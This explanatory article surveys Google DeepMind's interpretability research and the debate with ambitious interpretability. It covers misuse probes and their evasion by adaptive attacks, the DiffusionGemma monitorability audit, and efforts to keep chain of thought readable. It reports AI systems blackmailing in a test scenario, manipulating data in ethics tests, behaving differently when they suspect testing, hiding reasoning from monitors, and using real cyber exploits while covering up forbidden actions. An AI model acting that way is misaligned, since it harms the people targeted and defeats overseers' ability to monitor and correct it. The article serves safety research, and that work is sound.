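The team also tried to automate probe design with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The final one had an overall error of 2.53%, which the team could not distinguish statistically from the selected probe's. The search had also arrived at taking maxima over tokens.

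### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe and a language model can work together in a cascade. The probe scores every request, passes those below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. Most requests are clearly harmless, so the language model, which is expensive to run, has to read only a few.

With Flash as the second stage, the cascade sent it about 8% of cases and had a lower error than either classifier alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. That is about 2%, which is possible with 8% of cases going to Flash if those requests are shorter than average. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain. The saving is much clearer and would be worthwhile even if the cascade were only as accurate as Flash.

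Neither kind of classifier is secure against people who try to evade it. On a test set of attacks adapted to avoid detection, the selected probe missed 42.46% and Flash missed 20.65%. The team acknowledged that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The probes can catch ordinary misuse with less computation, but Google can't rely on them alone to stop a skilled attacker.

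### What is public about the deployment

Kramár and colleagues wrote that their findings had informed the successful deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. A Google workstream called Gemini Introspection worked with the team to add the probes. Shah and Farquhar wrote that the interpretability team also helped implement Google's production misuse mitigations. The published error rates come from prepared test sets, so they do not show how well the deployed probes perform on live traffic.

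A probe takes little compute to run, but installing one is difficult because it affects many parts of the software that runs Gemini. Shah and Farquhar say Google started on such mitigations well before it needed them because of the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from its most capable models. They also say most of the safety team's work on mitigations remains unpublished.

### Where Gemini's safety behaviour comes from

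The safety team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because they took a lot of effort and seemed like poor analogies for future risks. By 2026 it thought that today's models probably resemble the future systems that could greatly speed up AI research, so progress in aligning today's models might carry over to those systems. In a new area of work called Deep Alignment, the team chooses projects on that basis and works with Gemini teams to get them into production.

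In June 2026 Nanda's team published three studies on post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. These stages include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it learns from rewards for its own responses. Shah and Farquhar list the studies under Deep Alignment, but do not report that any of them has changed a released version of Gemini.

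*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) after pretraining, using Gemini's usual mixture of examples. The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task on which the model could cheat. The researchers also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers. The SFT-only models scored much like the production models throughout. The researchers had not expected this, and concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together. They did not extend the claim to other companies' models, and said it might not hold for later versions of Gemini.

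Readers who commented on the study doubted how much it shows about RL in general. One suggested that Google might be bad at using RL for safety, in which case the later stages would add little at Google but could add more elsewhere. The same reader thought the tests might miss the properties RL affects. Others asked what counts as SFT, whether the examples were exactly those used for the production models, and how much of the effect comes from pretraining. The effect of pretraining can't be determined from this comparison, because both models in each pair share the same pretraining. The comparison does support the narrower claim that SFT is a promising place to change how Gemini behaves on tests like these, and the team said it planned to intervene there.

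### Changing the training examples

When supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes an unwanted behaviour, removing the training examples that display it often works poorly. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* investigated why. It examined behaviours including date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

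The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, a model that did not have these behaviours, and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them. The resulting model showed both behaviours when the example responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both largely disappeared when the researchers used the original responses from Olmo's data, which other models had written. The prompts were the same, so the difference came from the teacher, the model that wrote the responses.

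They then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses in those cases with the Olmo ones removed the date confusion, but dropping those cases from the training data had almost no effect. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 cases that involved role-play. Apparently, the remaining Gemini responses were enough to teach the behaviour unless the training data also included examples of what to do instead. The researchers did not know which features of the data taught the behaviour. When deleting examples fails, developers may be able to correct a behaviour by supplying good responses from a better-behaved teacher.

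In the third study, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, the team tried to add good traits to Gemini 3 Flash rather than remove bad ones. They trained the model on invented blog posts, emails and other documents in which Gemini has the desired traits, and on example chats in which it displays them. The chats improved results on all four sets of safety tests, which differed considerably from the training data. The documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the gains from the chats. Scores on tests of general ability stayed mostly the same.

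Getting the documents to work took many weeks, and early attempts often badly damaged the model's abilities. Some models could list the traits when asked but didn't reliably show them in conversation. One early set of chats also taught the model to ask for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?". Each chat had looked reasonable on its own, but too many of them followed the same pattern.

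### Agents that compare models

Side effects like these are hard to catch with a fixed test, because someone has to think of the test first. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that looks for them by comparing two models. Earlier comparison methods used a fixed set of prompts, but this agent, itself a language model, writes its own prompts, sends them to both models and uses the answers to decide what to try next. It has at most ten turns and is told to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ.

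The researchers ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models. The agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when the user mentioned self-harm. It also found that when asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a male hero and often named him Elias Thorne.

When the two models were identical, the agent rarely reported a difference. In other tests, the researchers gave one model a hidden instruction, such as to reply in French to short prompts. The agent was better at identifying the changed behaviour than at working out what triggered it. On subtler changes, it almost always did better than a similar agent that had access to only one model.

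It failed on a version of Gemma 2 that other researchers had trained to assume its user was female. It reported differences that seemed real, including shorter and plainer answers, but not the assumption about gender. The researchers running the test attributed the failure to the model, because its training had changed much else besides. That is a fair criticism of the test model, but real training also changes many things at once, and a harmful change may not be the most noticeable one. Still, this project has the clearest record of use of the June projects. According to Shah and Farquhar, it had helped several Deep Alignment projects by July.

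### How Gemini interprets tests

In another June study, Google DeepMind examined three sets of scenarios from the safety team's own tests of Gemini's alignment. Gemini often acted unethically in them, even when its chain of thought showed it had recognised the situation as artificial. The researchers used another language model to classify what Gemini believed was happening. Gemini behaved better than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it thought it was solving a puzzle or taking part in a simulation. In one case it recognised an ethics test, manipulated the data anyway and called the scenario "an incredibly clever puzzle".

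This fits the finding that role-play examples help to transmit blackmail, but the researchers did not show that Gemini's beliefs caused its behaviour. The result is mainly useful as a warning to people who run such tests. A bad score may overstate how often Gemini would misbehave in real use, but a model that treats ethical problems as puzzles in a test could also treat them that way outside one.

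### The DiffusionGemma audit

The interpretability team examined a new kind of model, DiffusionGemma, for Google DeepMind's text diffusion team. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) introduced it in *DiffusionGemma* on 10 June as an experimental open model that generates text up to four times faster. An ordinary language model writes one token at a time, so anyone can read its reasoning as it proceeds. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block over as many as 48 steps. Between steps, it passes along a draft of the text and lists of numbers that people cannot read directly.

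In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) measured the model's possible loss of transparency by its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation between points that a person can interpret. If the lists of numbers are unreadable, DiffusionGemma's depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, or about a third of that in practice, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. When the researchers restricted the lists to tokens that DiffusionGemma considered at least 3% likely at each position, the model did as well as before on tests of ability. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of those tokens matched or resembled the final text at or near that position. If the lists therefore count as readable, the depth falls to 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

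Monitors could also infer about as much from DiffusionGemma's written reasoning as from Gemma 4's. This may be partly because long answers take several blocks, which the model writes in order. Within a block, its reasoning is harder to follow. When the researchers asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to answer first, it wrote 9, worked through the reasoning further on, and then went back and changed the answer to 8, a correction that readers of the finished text would not see.

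The audit's main purpose was to set a precedent. Google DeepMind's *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* recommends that developers carry out similar audits whenever a new design moves more of a model's reasoning out of text. Shah and Farquhar hope the audit will establish a standard practice, but they mention no change to DiffusionGemma as a result. A follow-up study, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, supported the conclusion that the model is easy to monitor, but found cases where models can learn to use information that a single token would not carry. Engels and colleagues themselves warned that a different design, or a large amount of RL, could make future models of this kind much less transparent.

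## The dispute between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability, December 2025 to December 2026

The Gemini probes and the DiffusionGemma audit needed only a partial understanding of the models. Since December 2025, when Nanda's team published its case for the pragmatic approach, the team and defenders of ambitious interpretability have argued publicly about whether partial understanding will be enough for more capable systems.

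### Gao's case for full understanding

That same month Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's interpretability team. Nanda and Anthropic's Jack Lindsey commented on his drafts.

Gao's first reason was that different hypotheses about a model can predict the same behaviour. For example, a scheming model and an honest one may act alike in every test. He compared behavioural experiments to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message gives little information, and together they can mislead, while a proper debugger can expose several false assumptions at once. The DeepMind team's shutdown experiment had this problem, because two explanations of Gemini's behaviour fitted the results equally well.

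He also argued that full understanding would carry over better to future systems, because developers who know why a safety method works can judge which changes might break it. He thought many pragmatic methods would certainly fail at some point, and that their users were hoping they would last long enough. Google DeepMind had already answered a similar objection. The team expected that if AGI arrived soon, the first truly dangerous systems would look fairly similar to today's language models, so studying the best current models was a sensible strategy. It added that much existing work in mechanistic interpretability does not transfer well either. This answer is weaker if AGI takes longer, because AI systems would have more time to change.

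### Feature quality and circuit faithfulness

Gao thought that ambitious work had better measures of progress than the reconstruction error of SAEs, and described two.

To test feature quality, a researcher writes an explanation of when a part of the network becomes active, uses it to predict that part's activations, and replaces the real values with the predictions. If the explanation is good, the model performs about as well as before.

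A circuit is a set of parts that supposedly work together to produce one behaviour. To show that a circuit is faithful, the researcher has to show that these parts are both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. In a demanding test called causal scrubbing, the researcher replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If performance drops, the explanation is incomplete.

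As evidence of progress, Gao compared a circuit found in 2022 with circuits from models he and his colleagues had trained. The 2022 circuit explained how a small language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. It had more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500, and the circuit left out the model's other main components. Gao and his colleagues trained models in which most of the connections are zero. They could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity in these models with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person could often understand the whole circuit in a day.

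Gao's group also used a somewhat stricter test than the 2022 study. Both groups disabled the parts outside the circuit by fixing them at their average values, but the earlier group averaged over prompts for the task, while Gao's group averaged over all the pretraining data. An average over the task's prompts can still contain useful information, such as that a name should come next, and this can hide gaps in the circuit.

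Gao acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, because his group had built its models to be easy to interpret while the 2022 researchers had studied an existing one. His group's test was also weaker than full causal scrubbing, and neurons picked at random from the sparse models were much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. On the strictest measures his group could devise, every existing technique scored zero. Gao took this to mean that the field had plenty of room to improve and should value rigour more. But when every technique scores zero, researchers cannot tell which is closest to succeeding, so for now they have to rely on weaker measures. These still assess how complete an explanation is, whereas the DeepMind team wants to know what people can do with it.

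Gao's next goal was a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. He did not expect sparse circuits to scale to the largest models, but he thought researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2 by studying an interpretable GPT-1.

### Could anyone understand a whole model?

One reader asked Gao what full understanding would consist of, and doubted that any version of it was both ambitious and possible. If it means that a person could answer any question about a model unaided, it is impossible, because models absorb more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in mind. Giving the person plenty of time for each question does not help, because to be certain of one answer they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again means accounting for all the detail.

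Gao could settle for good arguments that fall short of proof. The reader had once been more optimistic about this, but it is hard in practice because a network's components compensate for one another, and some attention heads, called negative heads, lower the score of the answer that the rest of the model promotes. The reader also saw no reason to call such a modest aim ambitious.

This is a convincing argument against certainty, but a weaker one against Gao's research. A circuit that passes a strict test is better supported than one that passes only a lenient test, even if nobody explains the whole model. Gao acknowledged that full understanding might be impossible and defended pursuing it as a big bet with a big payoff.

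Certainty matters most when researchers are checking a model for deception. In the 2025 interview, Wiblin pointed out to Nanda that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, deception could be in the other 10%. Nanda did not think any field of safety research could rule this out, but he thought a moderately reliable way to find deceptive AI would still be very helpful as one of several layers of protection.

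### New evidence from single neurons

In late 2026 the ambitious side gained unexpected evidence. Researchers had turned to SAEs partly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, as if networks packed in more concepts than they had neurons. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the early evidence for this idea, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he argues that he and others misread it. He and Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, had found an image model that seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons, for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

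He and his colleagues also examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, and estimated that roughly 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI in 2023 found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes most apparent mixtures to neurons that gradually extend their range. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". He warns that the percentages are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job.

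If Cammarata is right, the poor results of SAEs are weaker evidence against ambitious interpretability than they seemed, because SAEs were designed to get around a problem that hardly existed. Knowing what each neuron responds to is still far from knowing how neurons work together. In a response titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but noted that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to their unpublished designs. The response also cites a second Goodfire post, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. That loss is small, but nobody knows what the missing part was doing, a question the DeepMind team had already raised about SAEs.

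A mathematician who read Gao's post had raised the related possibility that each region of a model's inputs might have its own explanation, with no single explanation for all of them. In that case, a good explanation of a model's behaviour on familiar text might not help explain its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where safety researchers most need an explanation.

### Does planning for impact prevent discoveries?

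Richard Ngo, a safety researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the DeepMind team's choosing projects by their expected impact. He expected this approach to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them.

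Ngo was also disappointed with AI safety research more widely. He wrote that much of the field no longer even aspired to solve the problem of misaligned AI, and that pragmatic interpretability felt like another step in that direction. He later clarified that the team was not his main target and called its work significantly more principled than his other examples.

Rohin Shah, who leads the wider DeepMind safety group, replied that some people really do believe incremental work can reduce the risk substantially. He thought the vast majority of progress in the world happens this way. He broadly agreed that looking for principled approaches often produces more ideas than looking for the easiest partial fix, and thought Nanda would too. Another participant pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been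 trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning researchers had put this aside in favour of results that were easier to measure. He admitted that it is easy to make history fit such a theory.

The team anticipated the objection that it was choosing quick wins over breakthroughs, and conceded that this might be true. Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research the field needs, but thought there was probably too much already, because many researchers enjoy it most. They said the two-week limit on exploration was meant to prompt a conscious decision about what to do next. A researcher could stay with a hard problem by giving one approach two weeks and then trying another. The team answered "Maybe?" to the charge that it was giving up. It had given up on complete reverse-engineering, but believed it now had a better way to help AGI go well.

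Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for Ngo's view, because equally curious people who found nothing are mostly forgotten. The team made a similar point when it wrote that persevering with great ideas is easier than telling which ideas are great. But the team cannot count the discoveries its time limits might prevent, so its view also rests mostly on judgement.

### What happens when developers act on a warning sign

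If developers train a model until a deception probe no longer reacts, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way that the probe misses. One of Gao's supporters argued that this problem limits the usefulness of many pragmatic methods, because they find a signal and then optimise against it. Developers can keep the signal reliable for longer by using it to choose between training methods and never as a training target. The supporter thought that a full understanding of the model would have a much higher limit, because developers could trace bad behaviour to its cause and correct it there. A signal based on that understanding might also be harder to evade.

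Nanda has a similar concern about the chain of thought. He told Wiblin that the ability to read a model's reasoning was extraordinarily convenient but fragile, and that developers must not do anything that would make that reasoning uninformative.

Reading a model's chain of thought, one of the simplest pragmatic methods, was already becoming less informative by the end of 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey connects the problem with growing capabilities, so these cases do not show what happens when developers optimise against a signal. Anthropic responded by working harder on monitors that read activations, which is also a pragmatic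 choice.

### The charge that task scores crowd out understanding

In 2026 another critic described pragmatic interpretability as a trap. Researchers can ask whether they have learned something real about a model, or whether they have improved a score. The critic accepted that both matter, but expected researchers to favor the score because it is the only form of progress that everyone can see. Interpretability researchers also have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals, then compete with simpler methods that don't require it. The critic expected only projects that beat a baseline to survive, even if others taught researchers more.

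The critic's example was the natural language autoencoder, or NLA, a method for turning activations into readable text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA starts from two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both together to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

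The critic thought that NLAs failed to provide understanding and might also fail as safety tools. Their developers had warned that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that an NLA could describe things that are not there. The critic is right that NLAs do not explain any mechanism, but they have a better record as safety tools than the critic suggests. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, NLAs revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their findings with independent methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with NLAs did better than the baselines. Investigators still need to check what NLAs report with independent methods, because NLAs can invent things.

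The DeepMind team had written that a proxy task can itself test understanding, since researchers can use their explanation to make a falsifiable prediction and then check it. This answers the claim that scores and understanding must conflict, but the worry about which projects survive remains, because the team also thought that interpretability contributed to safety mostly through methods. Few detailed findings about today's models would be directly useful for future ones, so a project that explains a model well but produces no better method is harder to justify.

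### Was the disappointment foreseeable?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, since most people change direction quietly. He then wrote that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. Hendrycks had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and had left it out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 survey of research problems. He thought the community had let one approach dominate for too long, partly because it admired Olah too much.

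The team's acknowledgements partly support Hendrycks. The team credits several researchers there with making the same points earlier, and Shah with "being right about many of these points well before we were". However, some of those researchers had called for an approach like the one the team adopted, and the team still thinks the field has produced useful tools. Hendrycks's doubts about complete reverse-engineering look justified so far, but the usefulness of probes and steering is harder to reconcile with his view that the field has failed.

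### Does the team have to prove itself useful to Google?

To support its denial, the team pointed out that people outside AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had recommended broadly the same approach. The change can therefore be explained without commercial pressure. Gao's research is another reason to doubt that commercial pressure was the cause, since he still works on ambitious interpretability at OpenAI, which has commercial interests as strong as Google's.

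The team has also published findings unfavorable to Google, such as Gemini's misconduct in ethics tests. A team whose job was to make Gemini look good would probably have withheld them.

These facts make the team's answer credible, but they don show whether it could pursue a project that would help safety but hurt Google's business. Outsiders can't see which projects the team proposed but did not carry out, or which results it could not release. Shah and Farquhar have said that most of the safety group's work on mitigations is unpublished. That may be sensible, because details of a defence can help attackers, but it means the public record covers only selected work.

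### Anthropic's change of priorities

In 2025 Lindsey's group at Anthropic took an approach between the two camps. Its five members started with an interesting question, such as what a model's "assistant" persona is, or with a strange behaviour, and tried probes, steering and other tools until they understood it. They could often use the result in a practical task. The DeepMind team thought the group was unusually successful and had good reasons to follow its curiosity more freely, but did not expect many other researchers to be in the same position.

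Anthropic had long supported the ambitious goal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the aim as a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had mainly sought to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but now concentrated more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

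This was partly because fully explaining a model had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going better. Anthropic now bases production monitors on tools that do this, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The team also faced more urgent problems than before. Claude and other AI systems had used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To explain such incidents, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

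Anthropic's decision is significant support for the pragmatic side because the company had publicly committed itself to full understanding. The support is not entirely independent, since Lindsey had discussed these questions with the DeepMind team before its post appeared. The decision also does not show that the ambitious goal is impossible, because a company with urgent incidents to investigate might make the same choice even if it expected full understanding in ten years. Anthropic is continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

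### What each side would fund

Hardly anyone in the dispute wants only one kind of research. The DeepMind team wants some reverse-engineering to continue. The reader who thought full understanding was unattainable still liked most of the ambitious projects, and expected many to carry over better to very different AI systems. On the other side, the supporter who worried about optimising against signals called pragmatic interpretability "great" and objected only to the field abandoning ambitious work entirely. Another reader was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking complementary approaches, as long as both kept publishing.

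The two sides disagree about what the next researcher should do. The DeepMind team thinks that person should probably move towards pragmatic work, though it can't easily tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. To the team, most of the field seems to prefer curiosity-driven basic science, but only some of that work aims to explain a model completely.

Small models are a more concrete point of disagreement. Gao's plan depends on them, and one of his readers proposed a new laboratory that would fully understand models with one layer before moving on to two and then four. The DeepMind team worries that findings from toy models, or from language models as small as GPT-2 Small, may be quirks that do not generalise, so it expects such projects to justify their goal and their test especially well. That reader would call a project promising if it could produce useful results after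 ten years of work, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI. The DeepMind team thinks AGI may well arrive before then.
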